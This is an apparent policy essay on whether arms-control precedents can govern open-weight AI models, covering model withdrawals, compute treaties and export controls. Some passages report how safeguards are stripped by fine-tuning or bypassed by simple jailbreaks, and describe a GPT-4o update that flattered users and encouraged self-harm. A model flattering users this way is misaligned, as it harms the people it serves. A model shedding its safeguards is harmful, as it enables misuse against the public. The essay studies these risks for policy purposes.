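The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms that a real intruder would face. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

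CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Barry measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) published the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
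|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

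These figures do not show a clear trend. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in May 2026. All the estimates compare released models, so they leave out any stronger ones that closed developers are still testing. Models can also improve a lot in a few months. Epoch AI compares its 2026 average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

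AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic tried to use it that way. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, concludes that GLM-5.3, an open model, now has strong abilities of the same kind. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3, released in August, is somewhat weaker, comparable to models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Even so, the defenders' head start was probably less than a year.

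### The steps of disarmament applied to a file

Owners of chemical weapons declare their stockpile, inspectors locate and secure it, and then the owners destroy it while inspectors confirm the result. The table shows whether each step would work for the weights of an AI model.

| Step | Gas shells | Weights of a closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | The owner lists every depot and shell | The developer can list its copies | The developer can declare its own copy, but nobody has a list of the others |
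| Locate | Inspectors go to the depots | The copies are in known data centres | Download sites are easy to find, private disks are not |
| Secure | Seals and tags show whether anyone has removed a shell | Passwords, locks and logs limit copying | People already have copies |
| Destroy | Takes years and costs billions | Takes minutes | Takes minutes for each copy that somebody can find |
| Confirm | Inspectors watch the count reach zero | Possible if nobody has stolen a copy | Nobody can show that no copy is left |

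Software can identify a declared file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, much as a serial number identifies an artillery shell. A website can then block every upload with that hash. But changing a single weight gives the file a new hash, and the model will behave as it did before.

Securing a depot works because a thief has to remove something. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a seal on the original would not reveal the copying unless it also recorded every time someone read the file.

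Deleting files costs far less than destroying nerve gas, but any remaining copy can be used to replace all the deleted ones, much as a laboratory can regrow a germ from a single sample. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them obey an order to delete it, 100 complete copies remain.

Confirming that all weapons have been destroyed is hard too, as Syria's hidden bombs showed. But hidden model weights can be copied, and a disk that could hold GLM-5.3 is smaller than any of those bombs.

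### Attempts to take a model back

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central computer to switch off. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights, and to the programming site GitHub about a tool that downloaded them. The sites complied, but the BitTorrent copies stayed available. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

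In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights under a licence that let them pass copies on, and some reposted the model on Hugging Face.

Runway, which makes video-generation tools, waited much longer. It published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Eight months earlier, a Stanford researcher had reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through links in the public dataset used to train the model. The report recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked protections against making such images. After Runway's deletion, programs that fetched the model from the old address stopped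 working. But other users soon uploaded an identical copy to Hugging Face, and many modified versions had remained there.

None of these attempts removed the model from circulation, but they had some use, because many people will not search for a file once the obvious link stops working. Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, but know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Someone may also have withdrawn an unpopular model before anyone copied it, since such a case would attract no attention.

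### Switching off a closed model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user, and users didn't have to do anything. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, whose weights are published.

A government order can also lead a developer to shut off its models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export order that barred all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement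 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It believed officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order may well have been a mistake, but within hours it cut off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, whereas Meta could not have obeyed a similar order about LLaMA.

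Even this kind of shutdown is incomplete. Customers keep whatever the model has already written for them, including text that a competitor could use to train another model. The shutdown also works only if nobody has stolen the weights.

### Removing safeguards and adding abilities

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have downloaded and fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which this happened while users were training a model for something harmless, and ordinary tests often missed the change.

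Some open models have weak safeguards from the start. Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals and succeeded in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. These results call for some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests itself. But AISI had also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open models. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model would help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

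Fine-tuning can also add abilities. In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The original model mostly continued whatever text it received, but the new version, Alpaca, followed instructions like a commercial chatbot, though not as well. The work cost less than $600. Other people have since built software that lets models search the web, run programs and keep working on a task for hours. A developer's safety tests therefore measure what a model can do at release, and users may be able to do more with it a year later.

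### Protection that survives release

Researchers have looked for protection that survives any later changes to the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment in which they trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in some versions a small AI model then checked the flagged documents.

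The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on questions about that material, but did as well as the other models on unrelated subjects. The team then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still resisted learning it, and did so for more than ten times longer than models with earlier forms of protection.

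That result is encouraging, but an attack on that scale used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and a well-funded group could use more. The models were also small, and they could still use dangerous information when given it, so a model with a search engine might look up what it doesn't know.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues summarise what researchers had learned about filtering training data by March 2026. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. It seems to work for whole fields of science, and much less well for narrow topics or for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward, because a model that cannot find flaws in software cannot help to fix them either. OpenAI examined a filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Differences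 in how companies filter may explain why results vary, but companies seldom publish enough detail to check this.

Another approach is to train a finished model to resist later tampering. In 2024 one group reported that its method withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Other researchers then found that the protection could fail after small changes to the attack, and warned that such methods are easy to overrate. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. At most, a developer can hope to make removing them slow and expensive.

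A developer can instead estimate before release how much harm a model could enable. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and another in hacking. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its high-risk threshold in those fields. The biology version was only slightly ahead of open models already available, which helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

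This was a hard test, since few attackers had OpenAI's skill or equipment, but it could not account for techniques that nobody had invented yet. Comparing a new model with existing open ones also has a weakness when every developer does it, because each release may add only a little risk but raises the baseline for the next, and a dozen small increases can add up to a large one.

Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while chosen security partners tested the model. It then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. Such a delay gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release, but two weeks is very little time for companies to fix their software.

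### Misuse so far

The best-documented harm from open weights is the production of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making them.

The evidence on hacking is newer and less clear. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to publicly available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised online access to models that may well be closed, so the notice does not show how many of the attacks depended on open weights.

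It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to be easy to detect, though that may change.

When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair becomes public before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in a controlled experiment that the open model GLM-5.3 could use such repairs to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to open a web page to be attacked. Nobody has shown that criminals are doing this.

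Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert describes this as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thinks the strain on emergency security teams "seems like the system working". Disclosing a flaw is different from using it in an attack, and people who repair software also use AI to find flaws.

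Misuse of open models is harder to count than misuse of closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records and publish what they find, while someone running GLM-5.3 on rented chips doesn't have to report to anyone. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are harmless, though it would be just as wrong to assume that every unexplained attack used one.

### Benefits of open weights

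AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but also uses them in its safety research. Researchers can look inside an open model and change parts of it to see how it works, which customers of a closed model usually cannot do. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety studies of DeepSeek's R1 that the model's release made possible.

Businesses have more practical reasons. They can keep private data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and often pay less. In AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

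No company can change or retire an open model after publishing its weights. Anthropic's customers saw in June the risk of relying on a model that its developer controls. A hospital or foreign government may prefer to depend on a model that nobody in Washington can switch off.

Nobody has measured the total economic benefit of publishing model weights. *Beyond the Binary* infers it from related fields, and cites a study that suggests open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Most of that software has nothing to do with AI, so the figure is weak evidence of the value of the largest models, whose release is the most contentious.

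People also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Most hospitals lack engineers like Hugging Face's, who can put a new model to work in an emergency.

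## What an agreement could still control after weights are public

A hospital or a ransomware gang can keep a published model forever, but it needs chips to run the model and many more to train a better one. Most people also depend on a website or a cloud company to get the model or run it. Governments can regulate the supply of chips, the websites and the cloud companies.

| What to control | How it would work | Who could enforce it | Main ways round it |
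|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Track sales, register and inspect large clusters | Countries that make or host the chips | Smuggling, renting abroad, many small clusters |
| New large training runs | Cap the computing power for one model | Inspectors in data centres | Hidden clusters, more efficient training |
| Publication of the next model | Tests or a licence before release | The developer's own government | Release from another country, theft |
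| Hosting sites and cloud services | Remove files, check customers, filter requests | Regulators wherever the companies operate | File-sharing, foreign hosts, private hardware |
| Harmful use | Criminal law, checks on dangerous purchases | Police, courts and suppliers | Anonymity, working from abroad |

### Chips and data centres

Very few companies can make the chips that train leading models. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone makes one of the machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the supply of fast memory. China is building its own supply chain, so this bottleneck may not last.

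The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

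If that is right, chip controls can slow the arrival of the next open model, but they don't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Commentators disagree about how much the delay matters. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that computing power is now the deciding factor because Chinese and American models are nearly equal. An August 2026 article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads, because people worldwide adapt and improve open models.

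### A ban on the largest training runs

The most detailed plan for using chips to enforce a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They measure training by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

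| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run at the site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of published weights, but they think governments could prevent large modifications to them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to prevent those modifications.

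To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would watch the sites with cameras and power meters, and could repeat some of the declared work to check the declarations. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does.

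The choice of 16 chips follows from a simple calculation:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 working at half its top speed in a low-precision format performs just under 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The next table shows the same calculation for larger clusters, assuming equal efficiency, alongside the draft's estimates of how easily governments could find them.

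| H100 chips in one cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Exempt from registration | 2 years |
| 100 | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 3 hours |

The draft agreement is weakest against the mid-sized clusters in the table. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have cost roughly $31 million in 2025, which a government could easily afford, and could exceed the main limit in under two weeks. Inspectors would have to find it before then through sales records, electricity use or a tip-off, which is why the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

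The proposed agreement also provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours, but only if every member of its Executive Council agrees. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection requires a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

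The limits would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the amount that would require approval. Sixteen H100s could do that computation in a little over three hours.

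Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop a forbidden project, members could sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it. These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave with its reactors and enrichment plants.

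### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed limit on compute would become weaker as researchers found more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in *n* years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ × 3ⁿ FLOP today.

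| Years from now | A 10²⁴ FLOP run matches this much compute today | H100s needed to match 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

After a year, a lawful training run could match DeepSeek-V3, and after five years it could match a run with about 80 times as much compute. By then, a fifteenth of an H100 chip could do the work of 16 H100s today, so inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress. Finke likewise expects AI to keep improving under a cap on compute because data and algorithms will improve.

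The draft therefore forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also forbids research on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many scattered sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, though some 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

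They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and some of the difficulties they describe are serious. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI, and they would be hard to detect. The law is also uncertain. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government used that law to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this was constitutional.

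Other critics reject the whole approach. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, so restricting who may build them would require intrusive enforcement. They also argued that such restrictions would make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few hands, and they would rather spend the effort on defences. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well.

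Scher and colleagues agree that compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, but point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also think research bans would work mainly because most researchers want legal, paid jobs. That seems right for large companies, but it is much less convincing for a secret state programme, whose researchers would also have legal, paid jobs.

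### Running a model that is already dangerous

All of this assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If one were, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would require more invasive measures. It is easier to tell whether a data centre is training a new model than what an existing model is being asked to do.

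With its 16-chip exemption, the plan would fall far short of controlling use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and GLM-5.3 needs at most about 350 gigabytes in compressed form, so a cluster that nobody has to register could hold three copies. To stop people from running such a model, governments would have to track chips in much smaller numbers and inspect what their owners did with them.

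In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which have much stronger hacking abilities, came later. Neither is a superintelligence, and the draft treaty was not meant to stop hacking, but its main controls would not cover a dangerous model that became public before the treaty took effect.

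### Permission to publish the next model

Few companies can train a leading model, and each decides separately whether to publish its weights. A government can intervene in that decision if it has jurisdiction over the company, but American export law has mostly not restricted publication.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights because the Commerce Department thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that a foreign developer that used American chips could free its model from the controls by publishing its weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

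In June 2026, the United States applied export controls to AI models instead of chips for the first time, according to Lawfare. The order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and officials later reversed it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The US government has also begun a voluntary safety review of new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) attributes this omission partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies.

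Those who want some control over publication mostly propose tests instead of a ban. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers under which a developer would have to show that a model was safe enough for the degree of openness the developer wanted. Another article in Just Security backs Anthropic's suggestion of safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A useful test of an open model would have to remove its refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because users will remove them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of leading models in ways that independent auditors can check. This is plausible for a company's own training and testing, which leave records, but auditors cannot track what strangers do with a published model on their own computers.

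Much of the industry opposes restrictions. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter defending open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and OpenAI joined them days later. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run their own need chips. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a less self-interested case, arguing that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones and that American rules against them would give other countries the lead in open models. A third Just Security article says that export controls on open models would require developers to check users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

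Anthropic has a different reason to doubt that publication is the main problem. It most fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for conquest or repression, and it points out that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. Requiring a licence to publish would not restrict such a model, because China would not be publishing it.

### Free speech and national independence

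An American licensing law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, as the encryption rules did in the 1990s. Courts were willing to protect source code partly because programmers write and read it to exchange ideas. People don't write a model's weights by hand and can't read them as they read code, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than like speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and the text a model produces looks a lot like speech.

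Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected. Applied to AI, those rules would let a government delay a release briefly while it tested the model, but not leave an application undecided for a year.

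Other countries worry about depending on Washington. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from "the risk of export controls". Lawfare sees all three announcements as responses to the order. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

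Free Chinese models may also create dependence. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries 20 years ago. Ethiopia found that equipment hard to do without. The comparison is only partly apt, because no supplier can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. The supplier can still stop publishing new versions or change the terms for the chips and services that go with it.

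### China's draft controls

China may restrict open weights before the United States does. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as forbidding public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington.

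Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a three-level system. Developers could release basic models freely, leading models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. They also explain that Beijing would not want to end open release altogether, because it helps make up for China's shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers popular models to design for.

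On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, but future open-source exports of listed technologies would need a licence, through a simplified procedure.

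CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Two weeks before it appeared, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had predicted that the country's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, such a change could slow their spread more than any American law. But Beijing could reverse it at any time unless bound by an agreement with other countries.

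### Hosting sites and cloud services

Once a model is public, governments can still pressure the companies that distribute it. A regulator could order Hugging Face to remove a model and search engines to stop listing it. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Determined users would turn to file-sharing networks or foreign sites, as they did with LLaMA, but businesses would mostly comply because they have lawyers and insurers to satisfy.

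Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run them. A company that runs an open model for its customers can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out chips sees much less and would have to inspect its customers' private work to learn more, but it could verify who they are. Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could also refuse to rent chips to people in countries that had not joined.

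These controls work best on the largest models and become less effective as smaller models improve, because a user who can run a capable model on a laptop needs a cloud company only to run a larger one.

### Punishing harmful use

Governments can also leave models unregulated and punish people who misuse them. Hacking, fraud and making sexual images of children are already crimes in most countries, whatever software the offender uses. This approach leaves hospitals and researchers free to use open models, and it also covers crimes committed with closed models, stolen ones and those published years ago. But it depends on catching offenders, and many work from countries that will not extradite them.

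Some checks on biological weapons are possible before harm occurs. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments could require all of them to do so. Hacking has no comparable checkpoint, so defenders have to repair software before attackers can exploit it. Scher and colleagues support such defences but doubt they are enough, because some attacks may continue to require far fewer resources than defending against them, and attackers may act before the defences are ready.

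The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that supporters of regulating use want to spare developers from licences and technical standards, but finds that rules on use can be just as burdensome, and often much more so. Such rules may apply to every bank, school and clinic that adopts AI, rather than only a few dozen developers.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement on chips or training would have to include at least the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the U.S. government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

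Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

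None of these reported commitments limits chips, training or the release of weights, but they resemble the early steps of a staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft. The plan starts with joint declarations and lines of communication. The two governments would then notify each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits on them.

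## Whether free copying defeats the treaty precedents

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, the models people had already downloaded would still be on private computers. Many critics think this makes the old treaties useless as precedents.

1. Late agreements worked because each technology had a bottleneck that governments could control.
2. Published weights have no bottleneck, because anyone can copy them.
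3. A late agreement on AI would therefore fail.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits nuclear weapons well and CFCs fairly well, although illegal factories later made CFC-11 in secret. It fits chemical weapons poorly, and it is wrong about landmines. Almost any country can make landmines, yet members of the Ottawa Convention destroyed millions of them.

But the mine ban has worked mainly on governments that wanted to comply. The premise is much stronger if limited to the claim that governments need a bottleneck to control people who refuse to cooperate. This narrower claim matters for AI because hackers and terrorists will not sign a treaty. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI to malicious non-state groups.

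The second premise is less true of using a model than of copying it, because the largest published models need several data-centre chips to run, and training a better one takes thousands. McNamara (2024) suggests in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments can track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium. The need for data-centre chips does not limit the use of models small enough to run on a laptop.

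Even if both premises were true, the argument would need a third, that an agreement fails unless it controls the copies people already have. The NPT left five arsenals in place and the Montreal Protocol left old refrigerators running, because their negotiators mainly wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons and the future production of ozone-depleting chemicals. An agreement to stop the training of more powerful models could succeed while every published model stayed in use, but an agreement to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists could not succeed if a published model already had it.

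### Why copying might defeat a treaty

No earlier arms treaty covered anything that its owners could copy for free, improve at home and use without anyone noticing. Germs come closest, but growing and spreading them takes equipment and skill.

The holder of a copied AI model can improve it, whereas a stockpiled mine does not get better in storage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the holder can do without the developer's help or knowledge, including training the model for a new purpose, combining it with other models, compressing it and connecting it to software tools.

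Secret CFC-11 production showed up in air samples thousands of kilometres away. A model running on a private computer releases nothing comparable, and Casper and colleagues note that the spread, use and effects of open models are hard to track. The first sign of misuse may be the attack itself. Even then, investigators may not learn which model the attacker used, because users can remove the hidden labels that some developers put in a model's output, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

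For some harms, one copy may also be enough. A group trying to make a pathogen needs only one capable model, so deleting a million other copies would not hinder it.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is harder to keep from people than nuclear technology. The essay describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but chips are a weak substitute because smugglers have already taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

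In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and a society that had depended on it would have few other defences.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. They point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. Their point about weights is sound, but their claim that inspectors cannot check computing time is too strong, because inspectors could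 monitor a large data centre's power use and records.

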